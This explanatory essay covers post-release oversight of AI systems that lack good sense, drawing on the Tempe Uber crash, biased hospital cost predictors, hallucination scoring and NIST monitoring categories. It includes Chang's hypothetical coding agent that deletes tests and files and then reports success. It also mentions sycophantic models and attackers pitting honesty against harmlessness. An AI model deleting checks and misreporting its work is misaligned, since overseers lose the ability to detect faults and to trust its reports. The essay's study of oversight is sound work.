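# Evaluative oversight after release for AI systems built without good sense

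## What good sense and oversight after release mean

Evaluative oversight is the continuing assessment of an AI system's behavior after its release, by people or other systems with the power to correct it. It is needed because engineers build most AI systems to perform a task, such as driving a route or answering a question, and seldom build in a way to check whether performing the task makes sense in the case at hand. When it doesn't, someone or something outside the system has to notice. Work on how to arrange this oversight draws on accident investigation, the psychology of wisdom, and an older branch of engineering that deals with computers that manage themselves.

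### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (KPBS, 2019), in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at a point with no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets them out almost by the tenth of a second.

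The car's radar picked her up 5.6 seconds before impact, at a distance of about 350 feet. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then went back and forth between the two several times before settling for a while on a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Wrong labels alone might not have mattered so much, but each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been. It kept starting afresh with something that had no history and therefore no apparent direction of travel. The designers had also made no provision for jaywalkers. (Had the software tracked her steadily as a pedestrian, it might still have predicted a crossing path from her speed. It never got that far.)

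The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding it would have required braking harder than the limit Uber's engineers had set, 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g). For such emergencies, they had programmed a one-second pause in which the car would not brake at all. They were worried about false alarms, and the pause gave the software time to verify the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began. When it ended, no permitted amount of braking could prevent the collision, and the design ruled out braking hard only to make a collision less severe. The car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually, but hit the woman at 39 mph.

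The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking at the bottom of the centre console, where the phone was, and she looked down again about six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and it named her failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, including the victim's crossing where she did while impaired by drugs, Arizona's thin supervision of self-driving car tests, and several factors at Uber. The company had cut the crew from two operators to one about five months earlier. A camera recorded the operator, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely reviewed the video.

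These failures were foreseeable. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB cites a long line of research on automation complacency, in which people pay less attention when they supervise a machine that seldom fails. People get worse at catching failures as failures get rarer, so a plan that relies on an alert human weakens as the software improves. Operators also told investigators that they occasionally met pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and their training covered it, but that knowledge was not built into the software.

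After the crash, Uber changed its software to account for jaywalking, keep an object's history when its label changed, and phase out the pause before braking. It also went back to two operators per car. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the new software would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That is Uber's own estimate, but it suggests that the missing features were ordinary ones.

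The car was a test vehicle rather than a released product. It is relevant here because it was driving on a public road among people who had no part in the test, with a human in the seat whose only job was to supply the judgment the software lacked.

Karlan and Allen (2022), in *Engineered wisdom for learning machines*, open with the same crash. They see it as a failure of practical wisdom that began at the design stage, since Uber could have foreseen that its classifier would make mistakes and that a supervisor would grow bored and trusting after hours of smooth driving. That seems right. They later cite the NTSB for the view that the combination of human and machine was unsafe even if the algorithm was as safe as its makers could make it. The NTSB's findings don't support the idea that the algorithm was that safe. The agency found that the braking rule raised the risk, and that in some respects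 the software avoided collisions less well than Volvo's factory-fitted system, which Uber had switched off during autonomous driving. (In Volvo's own simulation, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's path.) So better software was an available remedy, as well as a more watchful operator.

### Good sense, wisdom and metacognition

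*Good sense* is the ability to notice that an action is unsuitable in the situation at hand, even when it fits the task as specified. It does not require knowing what to do instead. *Wisdom*, an older idea, also includes working out what to do.

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) describes wisdom as a set of abilities for problems that calculation cannot settle. The values at stake may not be measurable on a single scale, the possible outcomes may be impossible to list, or the situation may be far outside past experience. People handle such problems with what the paper calls object-level strategies: rules of thumb, stories about how things will unfold, and formal procedures such as a risk score. People have many of these strategies, and they conflict or fail. Managing them takes *metacognition*, monitoring and regulating one's own thinking, for example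 by recognising what one does not know.

In their account metacognition does this managing in three ways, and they illustrate each with an imagined person.

- **Seeking inputs.** Ron, a political consultant, supposes that his candidate has already lost and works out what might have caused it. His scenarios are only as good as his facts, so he has to check which facts he is missing.
- **Resolving conflicts between strategies.** Daphne is a world-class cardiologist whose junior colleague knows more about one patient's history. "Trust your judgment" and "trust people who know more" are both decent rules, and here they point in different directions.
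- **Monitoring outcomes.** Willa tells her quarrelling children to compromise for the sake of their relationship. If one child were taking advantage of the other, she would have to question her usual advice.

Willa's case is the closest to good sense as defined above, because a reliable rule has produced its usual output and that output is wrong for these two children. But it also depends on the other two functions, since she can't question the advice without first finding out what is going on between the children. Johnson and colleagues add that metacognition is not all of wisdom, because most psychological models also give a central place to concern for others. This matters for oversight because a system could be excellent at catching its own mistakes and still serve a bad goal very efficiently.

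Karlan and Allen divide practical wisdom differently, into breadth and metacognitive awareness. Breadth is the range of knowledge, understanding and skill that good judgment in a field requires. Metacognitive awareness lets a person form a sensible strategy for dealing with their own limits and those of their surroundings. Karlan and Allen give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 to learn from its conversations, and took down within twenty-four hours, after it began posting racist and sexist messages. The designers may have lacked breadth because they did not know what Twitter users would feed it, or they may have known but not thought through how repeated exposure would affect the bot. Someone else can supply missing knowledge, but a failure to think about limits requires a habit of testing them. Karlan and Allen want the people who use these systems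 to look for cases in which the systems fail.

They also treat wisdom as a matter of degree, which a person can have in one domain and lack in another, and they look for it in designers, programmers, marketers and users. On this view, good sense can be supplied from outside the algorithm, as long as some other part of the arrangement reliably has it.

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, thought the divide between people and machines went deeper. In an essay for Scientific American, *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, he separates *reckoning*, the manipulation of representations that a system receives as input, from *judgment*, which also checks those representations against the world. If the coffee cup in front of him seemed to leap two inches into the air, he would not believe it, but would suspect that he had blinked or that someone had jostled the desk. Since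 he knows the leap is impossible, he would look for a mistake, which might lie in his whole way of dividing up the scene.

By contrast, the Uber software classified one object as a vehicle, an unknown thing, a vehicle again and a bicycle within about three seconds. It treated each new label as a new object, though nothing on a road changes like that. A human driver who could not tell what was ahead would see that as a reason to slow down.

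Smith argued that no amount of data or processing power will take today's kind of AI from reckoning to judgment, because judgment needs a system that has something at stake and cares about the truth. One could object that a plain rule, "slow down when the label keeps changing", would have caught the Tempe error without any caring. But somebody has to think of each rule in advance, and Smith holds that no list of instructions can cover everything that matters. He gives the example of a child who has let a catastrophe happen and protests, "But I did everything you said!" Johnson and colleagues are more hopeful about machines and sketch ways of training or redesigning them for better metacognition, though they credit current language models with only rudimentary forms of it. The case for oversight does not depend on which view is right. It rests on the smaller claim that systems in use today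 lack enough *evaluative capacity*, meaning a part that assesses the system's own aims, limits and outputs and changes course accordingly.

A pure tool can do without good sense if its user has some. Nobody expects a spreadsheet to judge whether the budget in it is a good idea, and a driverless car can leave it to the passenger to decide whether the trip is worth making. But the user must also be paying attention, know enough to recognise a bad result, and have time to stop it. The operator in Tempe was not paying attention, and the person the car killed was not its user. Someone who asks a chatbot about a benefit rule usually can't recognise a bad answer, because they asked in order to learn the rule.

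### Testing, monitoring and oversight

Three activities go under similar names. *Testing before release* means running a system on cases that people have collected or imagined, and using the results to decide whether to release it and in what form. *Monitoring* is any measurement of the system after release. NIST, the US standards agency, has sorted it into categories. *Evaluative oversight* uses monitoring to gather evidence, and adds an assessment of what the measurements mean and the power to change something as a result.

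Eleven cameras on Uber's test car recorded its surroundings, and staff regularly reviewed segments of that footage to develop the software. Another camera faced inward and recorded the operator, but almost nobody with authority over the operators watched its video. The NTSB noted that regular review could have uncovered phone use and other breaches of procedure, and it would have given supervisors the chance to coach operators whose attention was drifting. Oversight can also fail in the opposite way, when a reviewer sees the problem clearly but has no means of getting anyone to fix it.

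Evaluative oversight is close to what safety engineers call safety assurance, which is part of the safety management systems used in aviation and adopted by other transport industries. Safety assurance means continually checking whether existing controls work and looking for new sources of risk. The NTSB found that Uber did this only sporadically, and recommended that the company finish building its safety management system.

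### The oversight loop

Computer engineers have already worked out the general shape of such a process, though for a much less delicate purpose. In 2001 IBM warned that software was becoming too complex for people to manage. Two of its researchers, Kephart and Chess (2003), made the case for *autonomic computing*, in which systems manage themselves once administrators have given them high-level objectives. The slides of IBM Research's *Autonomic Computing Research Challenges* (2005) show the standard design. A manager program oversees a "managed element", such as a database server, in four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. All four steps use a shared store of knowledge.

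Suppose the administrator of that server wants it to answer queries within one second. The manager program measures response times (monitor) and finds that they have risen to three seconds because memory is short (analyse). It calculates that moving a backup job to the night would free enough memory (plan), reschedules the job (execute), and goes back to measuring. The store of knowledge holds what every step needs, such as the target and the record of what worked last time.

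Evaluative oversight has the same four steps. People or systems collect evidence from live use, judge it, decide whether and when to act, and correct the system. A self-managing server can complete these steps in moments without a human, whereas overseeing a chatbot may require a panel of reviewers and take a month. The larger difference is that the goals in autonomic computing come from outside the loop. Kephart and Chess describe such systems as managing themselves according to an administrator's goals. The manager program can detect that the server takes three seconds instead of one, but no step in the loop would reveal that speed was the wrong goal because users would gladly have waited for more complete results.

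Evaluative oversight therefore requires that the people who set the criteria see what the reviewers find and can change the criteria in response. It must also be clear who has the authority to make those changes. On a server, the administrator has it. With a system that serves the public, it is often unclear whether the authority belongs to the developer (the organisation that built the system) or the deployer (the one that put it to use on its own customers, staff or citizens), and each may assume that the other has it.

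### An invented case: the benefits-advice assistant

In a hypothetical example with invented benefit rules, a public agency runs an AI assistant that answers questions about welfare benefits. The assistant handles 100,000 conversations a day. A software company built it on top of a language model, and the agency specified its task, which is to answer each question accurately, according to the published rules, in plain language.

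A man tells an assistant that his employer has cut his hours, that he can't pay the rent, and that he is moving to his sister's on Friday. He asks how to close his housing claim. Every sentence of the assistant's reply agrees with the rules. It names the right form and deadline, and warns him that he must pay back any money covering the days after he leaves.

Under those same rules, housing support goes up when income falls, and a closed claim takes six weeks to reopen. An experienced adviser would have asked whether he had reported the drop in pay instead of giving him the form. With the increase, he might be able to keep the flat. He didn't ask about it because he didn't know it existed, and the specification covers only the questions people ask.

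If the four steps are run on this conversation with accuracy as the goal, the log records the exchange, the analysis checks the answer against the rules and finds no error, and there is nothing to plan or execute. The man may well click the thumbs-up, because he got exactly what he came for. Collecting more data of the same sort will not reveal the problem. A reviewer who reads the exchange and wonders whether the man is better off for having asked has a fair chance of spotting it. The fault is in the goal, since the assistant met it perfectly.

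The agency could then change the criteria, perhaps by requiring the assistant to check for unclaimed support whenever someone wants to end a claim because of money. But some people close a claim for good reasons and don't want to discuss them with a chatbot, and asking everyone about their finances creates a privacy problem. Someone responsible for the agency's policy should weigh these concerns, and an engineer adjusting the assistant's instructions usually doesn't have that responsibility. Meanwhile, if one conversation in 2,000 goes the way this one did, the hypothetical assistant has 50 of them a day, and the log records all 50 as correct.

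## Why most deployed systems cannot judge their own conduct

The benefits assistant in the invented case answered the man's question correctly but could not recognize that he was asking the wrong question. Engineers could in principle build that ability in, and they have started to for some kinds of system. Four kinds need separate treatment. A *narrow predictor* turns a fixed set of facts into a score or a label, as a credit-scoring program does. A *recommender* ranks items such as videos or posts for each user. A *chat assistant* replies in free text. An *agent* is usually a language model too, but it can also take actions, such as editing files or sending messages, over many steps without a person approving each one.

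Hardly anyone thinks that a credit-scoring program reflects on its own aims. Language models can produce sentences about their own limits, and people disagree about whether those sentences are closely related to what the models then do.

### The proxy objective

A machine-learning system has to train on something measurable. Often nobody has measured what its makers want, so they choose a stand-in, called a *proxy objective*. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) analyzes a well-documented case of a proxy going wrong in American hospitals.

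Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer and colleagues studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, with data from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Unusually, they had the software's inputs and scores, as well as medical records showing how sick the patients turned out to be.

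The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year. It used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically put forward for the programme. If a patient scored between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the hospital asked their doctor to consider it.

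The software used cost as a measure of need. This was understandable, because sicker people do cost more on average and insurers keep good records of what they pay. But Black patients were getting less care for the same illnesses, and their care cost $1,801 less a year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons, including poverty, transport, doctors' attitudes and a well-founded distrust of the medical system. As a result, the software scored Black patients as healthier than they were. At the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3 percent more than the White patients' average of 3.8.

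The software looked fine when judged by how well it predicted cost, which was its target. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and the two groups' costs were also close among the highest scorers. An engineer who compared each year's predictions with the next year's bills would have found almost nothing to fix. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped, because the bias was in the costs themselves.

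The researchers estimated the effect of removing the bias in two ways, which are easy to confuse. First, they ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This increase measures the size of the gap and did not come from a working predictor. Second, they trained new predictors on the hospital's data, each with a different target. The highest-risk group was 14.1 percent Black when the target was total cost, and 26.7 percent Black when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year.

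The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health and cost, and the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758. The inputs, which still excluded race, and the training process stayed the same.

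Doctors at the hospital also had a say in who should enroll. The patients who enrolled were 19.2 percent Black, compared with the 18.3 percent expected from picking at random among patients with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues credit the doctors with redressing a small part of the bias, though by their own significance test the difference could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have given 26.9 percent. A human check on a score does little if the person has no separate measure of what the score is supposed to capture.

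Recommenders have the same problem with a different proxy. *Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026), a position paper, argues that social media platforms optimise for clicks, shares and time on the site because these are easy to count, and that these measures leave out users' long-term welfare and everyone who isn't a user. If outrage holds attention, the recommender learns to serve outrage. The argument is structural and the paper presents no new measurements, so it is little evidence of how much harm any particular platform does, but it does explain why a better recommender of the same design wouldn't detect the harm.

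Developers of chat assistants and agents use several proxies in succession. They train a language model to predict text, adjust it towards responses that human raters prefer, and compare versions on standard tests. Each stage can reward something other than good advice.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

A chat assistant with very little good sense would still be much safer if it reliably admitted when it didn't know something. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* how far models were from doing this. They asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

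"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces models' false answers back to *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to match the statistics of a huge body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has seen a person's birthday once, or never, has little basis for preferring that date to the other 364. The paper proves that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should be expected to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but the paper argues that the usual way of scoring models discourages this.

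Suppose a model is 30 percent sure of an answer. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". The expected scores are then

- guess: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.30
- "I don't know": 0

Over 100 questions like this, a model that guesses scores about 30 points and makes about 70 false statements, while a model that answers "I don't know" scores zero and makes no false statements. Guessing still scores higher on average when the model is only 1 percent sure.

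If a wrong answer costs a point, the guess is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.40, and the model does better to abstain. Kalai and colleagues propose a general version. The test tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. With confidence *p*, the expected score from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.5 makes an error cost one point, and a threshold of 0.9 makes it cost nine. (For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of two, but the formula gives three.)

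In a review of ten popular benchmarks, nine graded answers simply as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, a language model scores answers on a scale and may still rate an admission of ignorance below a passable answer that contains a falsehood.

Such grading also gives no credit for asking a clarifying question, which is closer to what the benefits assistant needed to do. If a test in the invented case asked how to close a housing claim, the answer key would list the form and the deadline, and a reply that began "Have you reported the drop in your pay?" would score zero.

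The benchmarks' share of the blame is less clear. OpenAI accepts in *Why language models hallucinate*, a shorter account for general readers, that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They presumably contribute indirectly, because developers choose training methods and model versions that do well on them. Preference training encourages hallucination more directly. Reward models, which score responses during that training, learn from human raters, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. A plausible invention can therefore score higher than an admission of ignorance. Raters also prefer answers that agree with them, according to research reviewed in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), and this pushes models towards the kind of flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw an update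 to GPT-4o in 2025.

There is some evidence that training after pretraining can make a model worse at estimating its own uncertainty. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, about 70 percent of the answers it gives a 70 percent probability are right. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, a model from 2023, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that it was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

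*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample, a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". The two results seem compatible, because Xu and colleagues count any departure from the true answer as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know", whereas Kalai and colleagues count an honest "I don't know" as valid. The second definition is more useful for someone giving advice to the public.

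Better scoring would therefore help with only part of the problem. The benefits assistant wasn't guessing, and it could have been 99 percent sure, with good reason, of everything it told the man.

### Checking its own work

Having a system review its own answer is also an unreliable way to catch mistakes. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois found that language models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes made it worse. This makes sense because the model that reviews the answer has the same knowledge and blind spots as the model that wrote it.

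That finding is now mostly outdated as a general claim about language models, because developers have since trained *reasoning models*, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered either two or three in each of ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out, checked each letter and reached the right answer, one. Spelling the word out helped because models receive text in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letter by letter.

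R1 may simply have done the task better the first time, rather than correcting an error. Either way, this kind of checking works because each step has a definite right answer that the model can find. Johnson and colleagues find a similar limit in mathematics, where models can assess on the easier problems whether a step led in the right direction.

Researchers have described ways to get a model to check its answers more carefully. One is to ask it "could you be wrong?", which leads it to draw on material about likely errors and biases. Another is to add a separate component that assesses each proposed output. But a model's account of how it reached an answer may not match the process that produced it, even when the prompt asks for its reasoning. An overseer can use such an account as a lead, but shouldn't accept it as proof that the model checked anything.

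Any check also needs a standard. A review for accuracy would not have caught the problem with the benefits assistant's reply. If the invented agency told its assistant to ask whether the man could avoid giving up his flat, a good current model might well spot the unclaimed support. But it would be applying good sense supplied by somebody at the agency who had noticed that accuracy was not enough.

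### No news of the consequences

People learn that their advice was bad partly because someone comes back and complains, but most deployed systems don't get this feedback. Obermeyer and colleagues note that even researchers rarely have a large system's inputs, outputs and eventual outcomes in one place. The hospital they studied had records of its patients' blood pressure and kidney function, but the software was trained on their bills.

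Recommenders get more feedback than anyone could read, often within seconds, but nearly all of it concerns the proxy they are built to optimize. A click shows that a headline got someone to open an article, but not whether that person was glad of it a week later. A recommender can therefore adapt very quickly and still move further from what its users would want on reflection.

A chat assistant usually receives no information about what happens after a conversation ends. If the man in the invented case later discovers the support he could have claimed, he may complain to the agency or to his sister, or he may not complain at all. In the six weeks it takes to reopen his claim, the assistant would handle another 2,100 conversations like his. Even if he told the assistant about the mistake, this would not normally change the model's training, and the next person would get the same advice. Chang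 makes the related point that agents without persistent memory cannot carry the record of a failure from one task to the next.

Within a single task, though, agents often have the best feedback of the four. A coding agent runs a program, reads the error message and tries again. This outside feedback lets the agent recover from many of its own mistakes. The agent learns whether the step worked, but a step can work without being what anyone wanted.

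Chang's example is a hypothetical coding agent told only to clean up a software repository. It deletes tests and awkward files, rewrites the documentation and reports success. The repository looks tidier, but it has lost the tests that detected faults, so no test failures appear. The example shows a difficulty that the hospital software did not have. An agent can remove the evidence of its own mistake without intending to hide it, because that evidence was among the things it was cleaning up.

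### What buyers pay for

Developers could put more work into all of these problems, but their customers give them limited reason to. The hospital software predicted cost, as is common across the industry. Obermeyer and colleagues report that when the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used tools of this type, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. In the researchers' own experiments, the patients ranked highest by the health-based predictor accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, against 16.5 percent for those ranked highest by the cost-based one. A hospital that used the Society's measure to choose between them would have picked the cost-based predictor, which overlooked more sick Black patients.

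Developers had reasons besides profit to use cost as a stand-in for health. Non-profit hospitals and government agencies built and used similar tools, and one aim of the care programmes was to save money. Clean numerical data were also available for cost but not for health.

Language models face the same kind of market. Kalai and colleagues imagine two otherwise similar models, one that signals its uncertainty and never hallucinates, and one that guesses whenever it is unsure. The guesser scores higher when answers are marked only right or wrong, so a buyer who reads the leaderboard will think it the better product. Specialised tests for hallucination exist but have not been widely adopted.

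Good sense is even harder to measure with a benchmark. Johnson and colleagues explain that a test of wisdom would have to describe a situation in rich detail and judge the reasoning as well as the result. Researchers have mostly tested whether models' confidence matches their accuracy, which is narrower and much easier to score. Chang concedes that the best evidence for wisdom so far is a set of cases.

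Good sense is also hard to sell in a demonstration. An assistant that asks a question before answering looks slower than one that answers at once, and an agent that stops to check whether it should delete a file looks less capable than one that finishes the job. Buyers see every delay but almost never see the disasters avoided. Still, the hospital case gives some reason for optimism, because the manufacturer confirmed the failure and started work on a repair once outsiders had measured it.

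### Evidence that language models have some judgment

Language models do have some evaluative capacity. Johnson and colleagues think current systems are short of wisdom, but they list several abilities that look like the beginnings of it. Models can monitor and control some of their internal activity in experiments that feed them readings of it. They can sort mathematical problems by the method needed to solve them, and they do well on tests of how to behave in relatively unambiguous social situations. Kadavath and colleagues, cited in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, found that larger models can give reasonably calibrated estimates of whether their answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions are right.

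But models still invent answers, and they struggle to understand their own goals and abilities or to weigh the strength of their evidence. Most of the successes come from tasks with a clear right answer. Johnson and colleagues distinguish this kind of self-monitoring from *perspectival metacognition*, which means coordinating several points of view that may partly conflict. The man's housing problem called for the second kind, because the rulebook did not contain the answer and his request, his interest in keeping the flat, and his right not to explain himself to a chatbot all mattered.

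The same authors think ordinary training is a poor way to produce this ability. It scores a model's output and ignores how the model reached it, so an answer can please a human judge for the wrong reasons. A model could learn to copy a wise person's decisions without learning how that person reaches them, and might then fail in a situation where it has no example to follow. As one remedy, they suggest having the model state its strategy along with its answer and rewarding it only when both are right. They also allow that no training will be enough without changes to the models' design.

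Developers have begun to write down the conduct they want and to train models towards it. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution. These documents cover questions that a task description leaves out, such as what a model should do when a user's instructions conflict with someone else's interests. They are the most direct attempt so far to put good sense into the system itself, and they also give outsiders a standard to judge it by.

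*Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) reports the philosopher Raphaël Millière's complaint that current training methods yield only "shallow alignment". On this view, a model learns to refuse certain requests and repeat certain safety phrases, but not to reason through a new case where two norms conflict. Attackers can exploit the conflict, for example by setting honesty against harmlessness.

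Fleig-Goldstein distinguishes conforming to a norm from being committed to it. A committed agent can break the norm, but it will criticise itself or accept criticism, and try to do better. By that standard, a chat assistant shows mixed signs of commitment. It may apologise when a user points out a mistake, then make the same mistake in the next conversation.

An overseer might reasonably not care whether an assistant is committed to its specification, provided that it conforms every time. But the people who write the specification can't foresee every case, and a commitment would be some assurance about the ones they missed. Looking inside the model can't yet settle whether it has that commitment. Fleig-Goldstein cites work showing that methods for reading a model's beliefs from its internal states fail under changes as basic as adding a "not" to a sentence. The main evidence is therefore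 the model's conduct, including its conduct in situations that nobody tested.

Chang rejects the more optimistic argument that good sense will come with greater intelligence because a clever enough system will work out what people really want. He argues that intelligence helps a system pursue a goal but does not by itself give it the authority to question that goal. This is convincing for the hospital software but weaker for language models, which learn from a vast record of people questioning goals. Chang accepts that a model might learn wise-looking reasoning from that record, but doubts that it would hold up far from the model's training. He points out that flattery and hallucination have persisted through several generations of much more capable models. This suggests that scale alone won't solve the problem, though it doesn't show that targeted training can't.

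### Which systems have evaluative capacity

Narrow predictors have none. The hospital software could have reported how uncertain it was about next year's bill, and it would still have had no representation of what the bill was for. Recommenders of the usual kind have none either. Their constant adjustment can look like self-correction, but it only ever brings them closer to the proxy. (Adding a language model to a recommender might change this, in which case the doubts about language models would apply to it.)

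Chat assistants can judge their own conduct, but not reliably. They can often recognise a gap in their knowledge or a flaw in a plan, especially when someone tells them what to look for. They are less dependable when nobody has asked or when the case has no clear right answer. Agents are similarly unreliable. They get better feedback during a task but have more ways to do damage, since deleting a file or sending a message can be hard to undo.

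An unreliable capacity for judgment is in some ways harder to manage than none. A hospital that knows its predictor has no judgment can ask a nurse to supply it. If the invented benefits assistant identified the unclaimed support nine times out of ten, the agency's staff could grow as complacent as the operator in Tempe and miss the tenth case.

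## Deciding what counts as sensible behaviour

In the invented case, the agency's dashboard might show that the assistant was online 99.9 percent of the time last month and that 98 percent of its answers agreed with the benefit rules. The man who closed his housing claim counts as a success on both measures. To catch cases like his, the agency needs criteria for a sensible reply that are clear enough for two people reading the same conversation to usually reach the same verdict.

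### What uptime and accuracy figures miss

Uptime shows only that a system responds, and accuracy can move separately from good sense, as it did in October 2025 when OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives test scores for the versions before and after. In conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, the share of responses that stayed within OpenAI's policy rose from 27.3 to 92.6 percent. In conversations about emotional dependence on the chatbot, it rose from 50.7 to 97.6 percent. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, went from 46 to 44 percent. Someone who tracked only factual accuracy would have concluded that the update did nothing, or made the model slightly worse. (Ordinary users would not have seen gains this large, because OpenAI built the two new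 tests around cases that its existing models handled badly.)

Tests of how people and AI systems interact have been rare. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) cite a December 2023 count in which fewer than 6 percent of generative AI evaluations considered such interaction. They give the example of AI-written code that works but that users often misunderstand and misapply. This code would pass a test that only runs it, so they suggest also testing whether people can read it.

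### NIST's six monitoring categories

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, is the broadest official attempt to classify what an overseer might measure. The report, published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, divides monitoring into six categories. The last column of the table below applies them to the invented agency.

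| Category | NIST's question | What the invented agency might check |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Whether answers still match the benefit rules after an update |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Outages and response times |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Whether people understand the advice and can use it |
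| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Attempts to extract other people's details |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Whether the agency stores conversations lawfully |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether people who use the assistant lose support they could have had |

The team began with 23 papers and drafted a set of categories from them. They also had three language models propose categories from the papers' abstracts, and used both sets to prepare a draft. In April and May 2025 they held three workshops, one for federal agencies, one for outside experts and a much larger one for members of NIST's AI Consortium. At the large workshop, participants proposed their own categories before they saw the draft, and then criticised it. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments and revised the categories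 as they went, and the team sorted excerpts from the literature, which had grown to 87 papers, in the same way. (The report gives a total of over 250 participants, but the attendance figures it lists, 33, 26 and 157, add up to 216.)

The categories therefore map what practitioners and researchers talk about. Nobody has tested whether they cover what actually goes wrong.

Good sense belongs mostly under human factors and large-scale impacts. Functionality would cover it only if the makers intended more than the task itself, and the benefits assistant worked exactly as its makers intended. Compliance would cover it only where a law or policy required it.

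Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and security a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that human factors may be underexplored. The comparison is loose, because they counted individual comments for the workshops and papers with at least one relevant excerpt for the literature. A few talkative participants could therefore skew the workshop count. Still, the problems people raised also suggest that human factors are underexplored. People mostly knew what they wanted to measure about functionality and asked how to measure it, but on human factors they lacked basic knowledge of who was using a system, what those users wanted and how their behaviour changed as they used it.

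The report lists the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get, as one of the barriers. An agency with no written criteria for good sense will tend to watch uptime and accuracy because it already has those numbers. But the six categories don't describe a good conversation, and describing one takes a more detailed document.

### Building a rubric

A *rubric* is a written set of criteria for grading an output or a conversation. The invented agency's reviewers could read perhaps 50 conversations, some from complaints and some picked at random, before writing any criteria.

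Some evidence supports starting with cases. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine software practitioners grade a language model's output with a tool that suggested criteria and turned them into automatic checks. For most participants, the model's task was to extract the names of people, products and the like from 100 tweets. Two participants graded some outputs before choosing criteria, and both found this very useful. Another, who had chosen criteria first, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples beforehand.

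The reviewers then name each failure they found in terms another reader can check, such as "ignored a pay cut that the person mentioned". "Unhelpful" is too vague, because people can mean very different things by it. For each failure, the reviewers describe what a bad, a middling and a good reply would look like. Several people then grade the same conversations without conferring, and the agency measures how closely they agree.

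The obvious measure is the percentage of conversations on which two reviewers give the same grade. It can mislead when most conversations are fine, because two reviewers who passed nearly everything without reading it would also agree nearly always. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

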